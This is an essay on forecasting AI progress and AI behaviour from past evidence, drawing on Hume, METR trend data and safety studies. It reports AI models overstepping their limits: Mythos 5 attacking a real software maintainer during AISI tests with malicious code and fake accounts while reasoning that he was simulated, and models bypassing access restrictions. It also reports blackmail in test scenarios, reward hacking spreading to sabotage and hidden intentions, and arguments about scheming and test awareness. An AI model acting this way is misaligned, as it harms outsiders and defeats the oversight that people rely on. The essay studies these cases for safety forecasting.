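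The public evidence that the pace of progress has doubled comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

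METR saw more evidence than readers can check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its conclusion deserves some weight because METR had unusual access and took no payment from Anthropic, but readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

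The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private statements differed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure might be higher. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

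Even a true doubling would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop could weaken at the middle step, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and extra AI workers cannot make up for a shortage indefinitely. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, since research has sped up without a matching acceleration in computing power. But he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, and that the question "could go either way".

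That seems a fair reading of limited evidence. It also makes a constant doubling time harder to defend, because the same evidence gives reasons to expect both faster progress and a later limit.

### A law, a local regularity or a by-product of investment

METR's trend line is not a law of nature, because the best summary of all events would hardly include one planet's results on one organisation's software tasks since 2019. The line also cannot continue indefinitely. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach that length in a little over four years if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in about eight years if it doubled every 7 months. METR could not then time anyone on a longer task, so it could not extend the measure further even if AI systems continued to improve.

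METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which rises fast and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. The table shows three curves that pass through five hours today and double every 4.3 months while far below any ceiling.

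| Ceiling on the horizon | A year ago | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 minutes | 35 hours | 239 hours | 1,657 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 44 minutes | 34 hours | 194 hours | 625 hours |
| 100 hours | 45 minutes | 27 hours | 72 hours | 95 hours |

No test could detect a difference of two minutes in last year's horizon. Even the forecasts for next year are well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. The record supports rapid growth for the next few months whichever of the three curves is used, but choosing between them for a three-year forecast requires a prior or some knowledge of what produces the growth. METR's method does not supply that knowledge. As *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out, the logistic curve for each system is a convenient description, not an account of how the system solves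 problems.

The trend may instead hold only for certain kinds of work. Norton holds that local facts justify inductions, and a fairly well-known fact about AI training is relevant here. Companies train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answers, as it can in much of software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures concentrated in these two fields, and warns that it may not be general. On this account, the trend will fail first where success is hard to check or slow to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. The account doesn't predict when that will happen, but a forecaster can already see the difference by comparing kinds of task.

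The growth may also result from investment. AI companies use their revenue to buy computing power, which helps them build better systems and earn more. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. If such spending drives the trend, progress should slow when investors lose confidence or when companies cannot get enough chips or electricity.

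Growth in total spending doesn't fully explain the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, cites an estimate that computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year, but spending on computing didn't accelerate to match. The essay suggests that companies got the extra speed by moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. They can do this only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, so the essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown yet, though one could still come in 2027.

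Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to a single jump in capability. *Over eight months of progress in two* asks whether Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually capable because the company used an unusually large amount of computing power. If so, progress should later slow towards its old rate. The paper's rough estimate of the computing power is close to what the industry-wide trend would predict. This counts against that explanation, although the amount could still have been high for Anthropic.

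The investment account is probably the most useful of the three for forecasting beyond the next few months, provided that it includes the research AI does as well as the money companies spend. Forecasters can check separately how fast companies are buying chips, what share of computing goes into reinforcement learning, and whether AI is still making researchers faster. Someone who expects a five-hour horizon to become 35 hours in a year can then say which of these must continue, and someone who expects 16 or 50 hours can say which they think will change.

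## Inferring how advanced AI systems will behave from how earlier ones behaved

In 1912 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose keeper fed it every day of its life and then wrung its neck. If the chicken had used Laplace's rule of succession, it would have grown more confident of being fed again after each feeding. On the morning it died, after 70 daily feedings, it would have put the chance of another at 71/72, or nearly 99%.

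The chicken's evidence covered only its own meals, not why the man kept chickens or what had happened to earlier ones. Suppose he either kept chickens as pets or killed them for meat at ten weeks. Both hypotheses predict 70 feedings in a row, so the feedings favour neither. A neighbour who had watched him raise and kill five earlier flocks would have made a better forecast. But she would have been using induction too, from flock to flock instead of day to day. The chicken's mistake was to rely on too narrow a record, and that is no reason to stop relying on experience.

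People forecasting how future AI systems will behave have a long record of earlier systems being helpful and mostly following instructions. Trends in capability aren't enough to predict behavior, because a system may be able to do something and never do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, says that finding out whether these systems will misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

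### The fund that always paid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, turned the problem into a dialogue about money in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). A spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that everyone who withdrew their money from Bernie Bankman's fund after two years got back 144% of it. He tells the audience that anyone who trusts observation must expect the same for the next investors. A character called the Epistemologist disagrees, and his argument goes roughly like this:

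1. People have seen past investors get their money. Nobody has seen the next investors get theirs.
2. To get from the first fact to the second, people need an assumption that connects them, and nobody has observed that either.
3. Bankman may be earning 20% a year and honestly passing it on. Or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money, because repaying early investors attracts more.
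4. Both theories fit every repayment so far.
5. So "the fund will go on paying" is as much a theory as "the fund will stop".
6. People therefore have to choose between the theories by what else they know, such as how hard it is to earn a steady 20% a year.

The spokesman complains that nobody can refute the fraud theory, since it doesn't specify when the fund will collapse. The Epistemologist replies that being easier to refute doesn't make a theory more likely. For example, one toss could refute the theory that a coin found in the street always lands heads, but that doesn't make it more likely than the theory that the coin is fair, which no toss could refute.

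A scientist in the audience still feels that extending the record takes less theory than predicting a collapse. The Epistemologist asks whether he then expects the fund to keep paying until the end of the universe. The scientist says he would extend the record only within present circumstances, and not to a time after a nuclear war. But the fraud theory also extends the record only within certain circumstances, those before Bankman takes the money. This is Goodman's problem about green and grue with a more realistic alternative, and adding "present circumstances" does not solve it. Yudkowsky accepts simple extrapolation for the mass of an electron, because the electron has no known parts and nothing else people know gives them reason to expect its mass to change.

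Steps 1 and 2 are Hume's argument, and they seem right. Step 4 needs a qualification, because a long record can count against fraud. Suppose an investor starts by giving Bankman a 10% chance of being honest, and thinks a fraud like this has a 20% chance of collapsing in any year. After five years of full repayment, the chance that he is honest rises to about 25%. If new money comes in so fast that a fraud could not have collapsed yet, the chance stays at 10%. The record supports honesty only to the extent that a dishonest manager was likely to have been caught or gone bankrupt by now.

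Yudkowsky applies the dialogue to AI in four stages. Early systems are not capable enough to consider harming anyone. Somewhat later ones talk about it, and companies train them to stop. More capable ones recognise what their developers want to see and show it to them, and the most capable ones act once they calculate that they would win. If this sketch is right, good conduct at the third stage is like Bankman's repayments, because a dangerous system would behave well too.

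An optimist can reply that a hidden motive compatible with every record needs separate evidence. Anyone could suspect the baker of planning to poison the bread next year, and every good loaf would fit the suspicion. People take the fraud theory seriously because they have a wider set of observations, like the neighbour's five flocks. They know of many frauds and very few funds that reliably earn 20%. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that behaved well until they were powerful enough not to.

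This is a good reply, and Yudkowsky has largely accepted it in step 6. He also calls his own stages vastly oversimplified. The dialogue therefore shows that good conduct so far doesn't settle the matter, but it gives little reason to think the danger is likely. Yudkowsky also makes the opposing view easier to refute by giving it to a salesman who shouts slogans. A more serious opponent would talk about how companies train their systems and what that training tends to produce.

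### Counting possible motives

Because there is no record of AI systems turning on people, some writers have tried to estimate a prior by counting the goals a system could have. AI safety researchers describe a system as scheming if it behaves well during training in order to gain power later for its own goals. A well-behaved system that isn't scheming must have fairly benign goals, but a schemer could have almost any goals, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well until it was free to pursue them. The argument goes that training will probably produce a schemer because there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed versions of this argument in a report on scheming.

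In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that similar counting would show that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and then has to label 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with perfect results in training, and nearly all get only about half right. Yet trained networks often get more than 900 right. Training evidently favours some outcomes far more than others, so the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability, leads to bad predictions.

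One answer is that Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument, which does not treat all goals as equally probable. It claims only that many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training, so people should take scheming seriously unless they know why training would avoid it. This version is harder to refute but is much weaker evidence.

Engineers have learned to make networks work on new photographs, which is some evidence that training favours simple and useful solutions, but weaker evidence that it avoids scheming. Networks that merely memorise their training examples are a familiar problem, and engineers found ways to prevent it partly because they could detect it by testing networks on photographs kept out of training. A scheming system would pass that check, because it would behave well on new tests too.

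Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible motives is almost worthless as evidence unless we also know how training weights them. But refuting a bad argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely. Both sides need experiments to find out what training produces.

### Why a good record can mislead

A system may have learned something other than what its record suggests. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent reliably reached the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it often ran past it to the right-hand end. "It goes to the coin" and "it goes to the right" fitted the training record equally well, so observers could make the wrong prediction without the agent hiding anything. As with Hume's Indian prince, past experience did not cover the new circumstances.

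A record can also mislead because the system can tell when people are testing it. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, so their speed past the cameras is a poor guide to their speed on the rest of the road. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. When a system can tell tests from ordinary use, we can no longer assume that the two are exchangeable, and more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

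The third difficulty is that the object of study keeps changing. A birdwatcher can use the first hundred swans as evidence about the next because the species doesn't change while she counts. AI companies redesign their systems every few months, and by the time researchers have studied one thoroughly, most people may be using its successor. Models that share a company's name for the series may not form a kind in Quine's sense. Developers sometimes limit their claims accordingly. Anthropic, for example, argued in a 2025 risk report that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, which left the question open for later ones.

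Although AI systems keep changing, past models still provide evidence about new ones because companies reuse training methods and data. Someone who expects a new model to behave like the old one assumes that whatever caused the old model's behavior is still present. They can sometimes check this by finding out whether the company has changed its training methods or data.

### The attack of July 2026

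In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's general-release models have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

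AISI had not expected this. It had not told the model to leave outsiders alone, and Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with safety training. That expectation was an induction from how earlier models had behaved, and it had some support. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But refraining from sabotage as a coding assistant differs from refraining from attacking outsiders during a hacking exercise. Cyber Daily also reports that AISI had set the tasks up incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

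Anthropic attributes the July incidents partly to reasoning biased towards finishing a task and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company had already described both faults in the reports it publishes with its models. A forecaster who expected those faults to continue would have made a better prediction than one who relied on the clean tests.

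In their October study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case without an internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the person was real and unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

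With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as going ahead with it.) When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. So an explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, but it didn't stop when given only facts from which it could have worked out that it should.

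Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they saw a clear gap in three models. Even that result is a problem for predicting a model's conduct by interviewing it. A model's answers are evidence of how it answers questions, and people need separate evidence that it acts on those answers during a long and difficult task.

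Reading a model's written reasoning helped more, but it could still mislead. Mythos 5 often wrote that the person it was attacking was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for this claim when asked. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such files. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the actual year. All these mistakes favoured continuing the attack. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", although they admit that their evidence about its cause is indirect. If they are right, someone who checks a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions may find only a sincere-looking explanation of why the action is harmless.

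### A hundred simulated exercises

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an approved target, and ran eight models through them two to five times each. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main obstacle stated in its reasoning.

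| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
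| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 had a perfect record over 500 runs, so Laplace's rule would give a 1/502 chance, or about 0.2%, that the next run would go wrong. This may be a fair forecast for GPT-5.5 in another exercise of the same kind, but for GPT-6 Astra it would have been too low by a factor of about 160. The reasons in the last column would have been more useful than the record, because a model that stops at practical difficulties may not stop once it, or its successor, can overcome them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from their successors.

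The 32% result for GPT-6 Astra may be too high as a forecast for real use, however. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

Test awareness creates the opposite uncertainty about Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. The later Anthropic models, which hardly ever attacked, suspected a test much more often. Their better behaviour could come from better training or a better ability to recognise such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

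That caution seems right. Comparing only the runs in which a model shows no suspicion may not be enough, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Running more exercises would reduce the uncertainty about how Opus 5.5 behaves in such exercises, but it wouldn't help answer this question. Less recognisable tests, or good records of real use, would help more.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding a model's bad behaviour because it thinks nothing is real. The July incident strongly supports their advice, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that, in 0.76% of its own internal traffic, its models' reasoning indicated that they thought they were in a simulation, although the work was real. That is only about one case in 130, but a company whose staff give models thousands of tasks a day would see dozens of cases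 a day.

### From tests to ordinary use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is closer to ordinary conditions because it includes the company's own everyday use of Claude as well as tests. It describes four kinds of conduct: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on access to data, and bypassing the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects and considers them much less serious than the hacking incidents.

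These cases make it harder to dismiss the July incident as a product of strange test conditions. In several of them the model met an obstacle and worked around it, which is a mild version of what Mythos 5 did when it could not solve AISI's task. But the report includes only cases that Anthropic noticed, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such behavior occurs.

A forecaster who wants frequencies might turn to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. It describes a search through roughly 481 million records of model activity. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to examine more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

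| Evidence | Serious cases | Number examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's search | 4 | 481 million records | about 1 in 120 million |

Neither rate is a forecast of how next year's models will behave when customers use them. The first comes from one model, without safeguards, working on tasks that seemed to have no solution. The second includes vast numbers of records in which the model had no internet access and could not have attacked anyone. Anthropic also counts only break-ins, while the nine runs include lesser offences. Before using either figure, a forecaster has to decide which circumstances matter, such as whether the model is stuck, whether it can reach outsiders and whether anything stops it. Yudkowsky advises relying on the record of a class of cases only if there is just one defensible choice of class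 and the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. Neither condition holds for next year's models.

The evidence does support more limited predictions about models and conditions close to those researchers have examined. If a company gives a model similar to Mythos 5 a very hard task, internet access and no clear limits, it should expect the model to overstep sometimes. If the company states the limits explicitly, it should expect this to happen much less often, but still occasionally.

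### Evidence from training and from inside the system

An investor who distrusts Bankman's record of repayment can ask for an audit. Researchers hope to do something similar with an AI system by studying how it acquired its tendencies, or what happens inside it when it acts.

Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this to internet text in the training data that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer behave this way. Someone who knows this explanation can predict more than someone who knows only how often a model has blackmailed fictional people. They would expect misconduct in other situations that resemble stories about evil AI, and less of it after a change in the training.

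Another experiment suggests that a model that learns to cheat in training can start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which researchers trained an experimental model on real programming tasks and examined what happened when it learned to cheat on them. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. A developer who discovers that a new system cheated in training therefore has reason to worry about how it will behave elsewhere, even if it has behaved well there so far.

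Such explanations can still fail in the next case. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a later study with new scenarios found other failures, including altered records and a hidden change to code. Fixing the tested behaviour evidently did not fix everything that might cause similar behaviour.

There is less evidence about internal mechanisms. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity, which they labelled "desperation", in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. This finding does not depend on whether the model feels anything. If the pattern works the same way elsewhere, researchers could use it to predict misconduct in untested situations. It would also be harder for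 a model to disguise than its answers to questions, though nobody has shown that disguising it is impossible.

This reasoning also relies on induction. The researchers saw the pattern accompany misconduct in one model under certain conditions, and anyone who uses it to predict another model's conduct assumes that the connection will hold there. Knowing the mechanism does not solve Hume's problem here, just as it did not with enzymes and starch.

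Examining a system's internals can still help choose between hypotheses that its past conduct leaves equally probable. An auditor who examines Bankman's accounts relies on bank statements because they have usually been accurate. But an honest fund's accounts differ from a fraudulent one's, even if both have repaid their investors equally well. AI researchers are still learning which internal patterns distinguish a system that behaves well generally from one that behaves well only when tested. They need to study systems of both kinds, then check whether the difference they find also holds in the next model.

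## How much confidence about the long-range future of AI a Humean can allow

Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about very advanced AI, and one entrant used Hume to argue against strong views on whether it will destroy humanity. The argument runs roughly like this:

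1. People learn what causes what only from experience.
2. Whether a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe is a question about cause and effect.
3. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence.
4. So nobody can answer the question by reasoning alone (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. History depends on so many circumstances that long chains of reasoning about a society's future usually fail.
6. So strong views about catastrophe are unwarranted (from 4 and 5).

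The entrant concluded from this that people should widen their range of estimates and give more weight to experiments, but continue safety research.

The American economist Tyler Cowen had gone further in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He pointed out that nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would bring. He also thought that people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. Yet he concluded that "we should take the plunge" and press on with AI.

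Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) combines a similar distrust of armchair reasoning with much more worry. The company described three possibilities for making AI safe: existing methods are nearly good enough, the problem is hard but solvable, or it cannot be solved. Because the worst case might look like the best until systems became very powerful, Anthropic wanted people to act as if they might be in the worst case until they had enough evidence that they were not. It was more confident about capabilities, and expected rapid progress to continue because more computing power had reliably produced better systems. It also argued that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, a conclusion that suits its commercial interests because it sells such models.

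### Predicting what nobody has seen

The first four steps of the contest argument are sound, but they rule out less than they seem to. Most people who predict catastrophe don't rely on reasoning alone. They combine observed regularities, and this sometimes predicts things that have never happened before very well.

Nobody had landed on the Moon before July 1969, but engineers could work out how to get there. They had long experience of gravity, rocket engines and radio, and no reason to think that these would work differently on the way. They knew much less about the Moon's surface. The astronomer Thomas Gold had suggested that deep dust covered much of it. Engineers could not work out from the laws of motion whether he was right, but they learned more in 1966, when uncrewed craft landed and did not sink.

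Forecasts of AI catastrophe also combine regularities. For example, researchers have observed that training sometimes produces a goal the system's designers did not intend, and that systems pursuing a goal sometimes work around obstacles. But nobody has measured these regularities as precisely as gravity, and all the evidence comes from systems weaker than the ones in the forecasts. Like Hume's Indian prince, forecasters are extending a record to conditions it does not cover. Their forecasts therefore have some support from experience, though much less than the engineers had.

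Hume partly supports the entrant's fifth step in his essay *Of Commerce*. Anyone planning a particular affair, he says, should not "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset it. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. But Hume adds that on general subjects our speculations "can scarcely ever be too fine, provided they be just". A blacksmith in 1450 could not have predicted the computer chip, but he could safely have predicted that a town storing gunpowder beside its forges would have an explosion sooner or later, because so many different accidents could set it off.

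Much therefore depends on whether catastrophe needs one particular chain of events or could come about in many ways. Neither experience nor the contest argument has settled this.

### Confidence that all will be well

The same argument applies equally to optimists. Whether a superintelligence would be harmless is also a question about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of one being harmless. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore distrust an estimate of a 99.9% chance of safety as much as one of doom.

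In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of missing this. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

One way Alexander considers of getting a low probability out of ignorance is to use a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent human-like species has followed a less intelligent one, and Alexander says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. That history is doubtful, because fossils rarely show why a species died out. Alexander argues that anyone using a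 base rate has to justify choosing one class of cases over the other, and that Cowen had not.

The second way is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give each 1%. Alexander objects that the figure depends on how finely someone divides the list. This problem with the principle of indifference also affects his own advice, which is to give 50% to any statement one is totally uncertain about. Someone totally uncertain about AI would give 50% each to "AI destroys humanity", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little", which adds up to 150%.

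Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who does not infer safety from ignorance alone. Cowen argues that the long period of stability Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, that AI could help with other dangers, and that waiting would mean getting a Chinese version of the same problem. But these are also predictions about the effects of a radical new technology, and he says nobody can make such predictions. In the summer of 2026, Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

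For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen had wrongly called recent AI progress unpredictable too, and that the people who predicted it are the ones worried about controlling AI. Their success is a reason to take their forecasts of capability seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about how such systems will behave, because that is a different kind of forecast.

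### What uncertainty does to a small probability

Someone who follows the contest entrant's advice and widens their range of estimates may end up more worried. Suppose a woman puts the chance of disaster at 1%, then admits that it could equally well be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. For a decision about a single event, she should use the average, 3.7%. Someone who began at 95% would probably lower the estimate.

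The effect also depends on how the steps of a forecast combine. Suppose a disaster requires four things to happen, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. She then decides that each chance is really either 10% or 90%, but can't tell which. The table compares the resulting chance of disaster with a case in which four things must all happen for people to be *safe*.

| | Each chance is 50% | Each is 10% or 90%, separately | All are 10% or all are 90% |
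|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster needs all four | 6% | 6% on average, 0.8% in the middle case | 33% |
| Safety needs all four | 94% | 94% on average, 99.2% in the middle case | 67% |

If the uncertainties are independent, the average stays the same, though the median becomes more extreme. If they share a source, the average moves towards 50%, whether it started above or below. They could easily share one, because a single fact, such as how easy AI is to control, might affect all four steps.

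This helps explain why people who take uncertainty seriously reach opposite results. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and calls averages misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers a model with several layers of protection and argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone indifferent about them should give doom a higher probability than they might at first.

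Bates may be right about the typical case, but a person deciding on precautions needs the average over all cases, including the rare bad ones. Homeowners have good reason to buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

### Arguments that prediction will fail altogether

Some writers think advanced AI will defeat prediction itself. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum entered the same contest with an argument about any system that can deliberate, or weigh up reasons before acting. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason as follows:

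1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out.
2. If people had a method for predicting with certainty whether a sufficiently intelligent system would act safely, the system could apply the method to itself and so predict its own deliberation.
3. So there can be no such method.

The first premise rests on the intuition that nobody can know how they will weigh the reasons without weighing them. The second rests on the claims that a usable method would have to be simpler than the system and that the system could run anything sufficiently simpler than itself.

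Even if both premises are true, the conclusion only rules out certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede this, since a person can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But they also doubt that anyone could predict with known margins of error. They cite a theorem that a good regulator of a system must contain a model of it, and infer that anything able to control an advanced AI would be about as complex and dangerous as the AI itself. That inference looks hasty, since a thermostat keeps a room warm by responding only to the temperature, without tracking how the air moves.

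They also decline to give a probability of catastrophe but say that their argument is a reason to think it more likely. Unpredictability alone cannot support that conclusion. They would also need the premise that most of the things an unpredictable system might do are disastrous. Arguing this way is close to counting possible motives, and we can learn little from such a count without evidence about which motives training favours.

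In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (2021), Milan Ćirković and Mark Walker expect prediction to get worse across the whole universe. They argue that technology brings more of the world within reach of deliberate action, and that whatever people can act on is harder to predict. In 1945 astronomers could forecast the 1986 return of Halley's Comet with great confidence. Astronomers now have better instruments, but Ćirković and Walker think we should be less confident about the return due on 28 July 2061, because by then many countries and companies may be able to knock the comet off course.

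Ćirković and Walker compare the change to a pack of cards. If a dealer turns over the cards again and again without shuffling, anyone who has seen all 52 can predict the next one every time. If the dealer reshuffles after every card, the same person will be right once in 52 tries. Ćirković and Walker think the world is moving slowly from the first kind of game towards the second. They think the uniformity principle is probably false, whereas Hume argued that no argument supports it.

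The comet example is convincing, but the generalisation from it is not, because people often use technology to make things *more* predictable. A dam evens out a river's flow, and a timetable tells passengers where a train will be at 8.15 tomorrow. Hume thought human conduct could be as reliable as physical objects, and observed that a prisoner expects the gaoler to stop an escape as surely as the walls will (E 8.19). Ćirković and Walker admit that their thesis would fail if the social sciences became much better at prediction, perhaps with the help of AI, though they think this unlikely.

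John Norton's empiricism suggests a better response than either kind of pessimism. In *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended*, Norton (2025) holds that experience, including instrument readings, can support claims about the world that go far beyond what anyone has observed, and that nothing else can. He contrasts this with "Big-E" empiricism, which holds that people can learn from experience only about experience itself. Norton accepts that an inductive conclusion may be wrong, but he sees no reason for general scepticism in this, because strong support makes failure unlikely.

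On this view, how much anyone can predict about an advanced system depends on their evidence about it, and no general principle fixes that in advance. Sweeping claims about what people can never know have a poor record. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody could know what the Sun is made of. Within a few decades, Norman Lockyer found a line in the spectrum of sunlight that turned out to come from a new element, helium.

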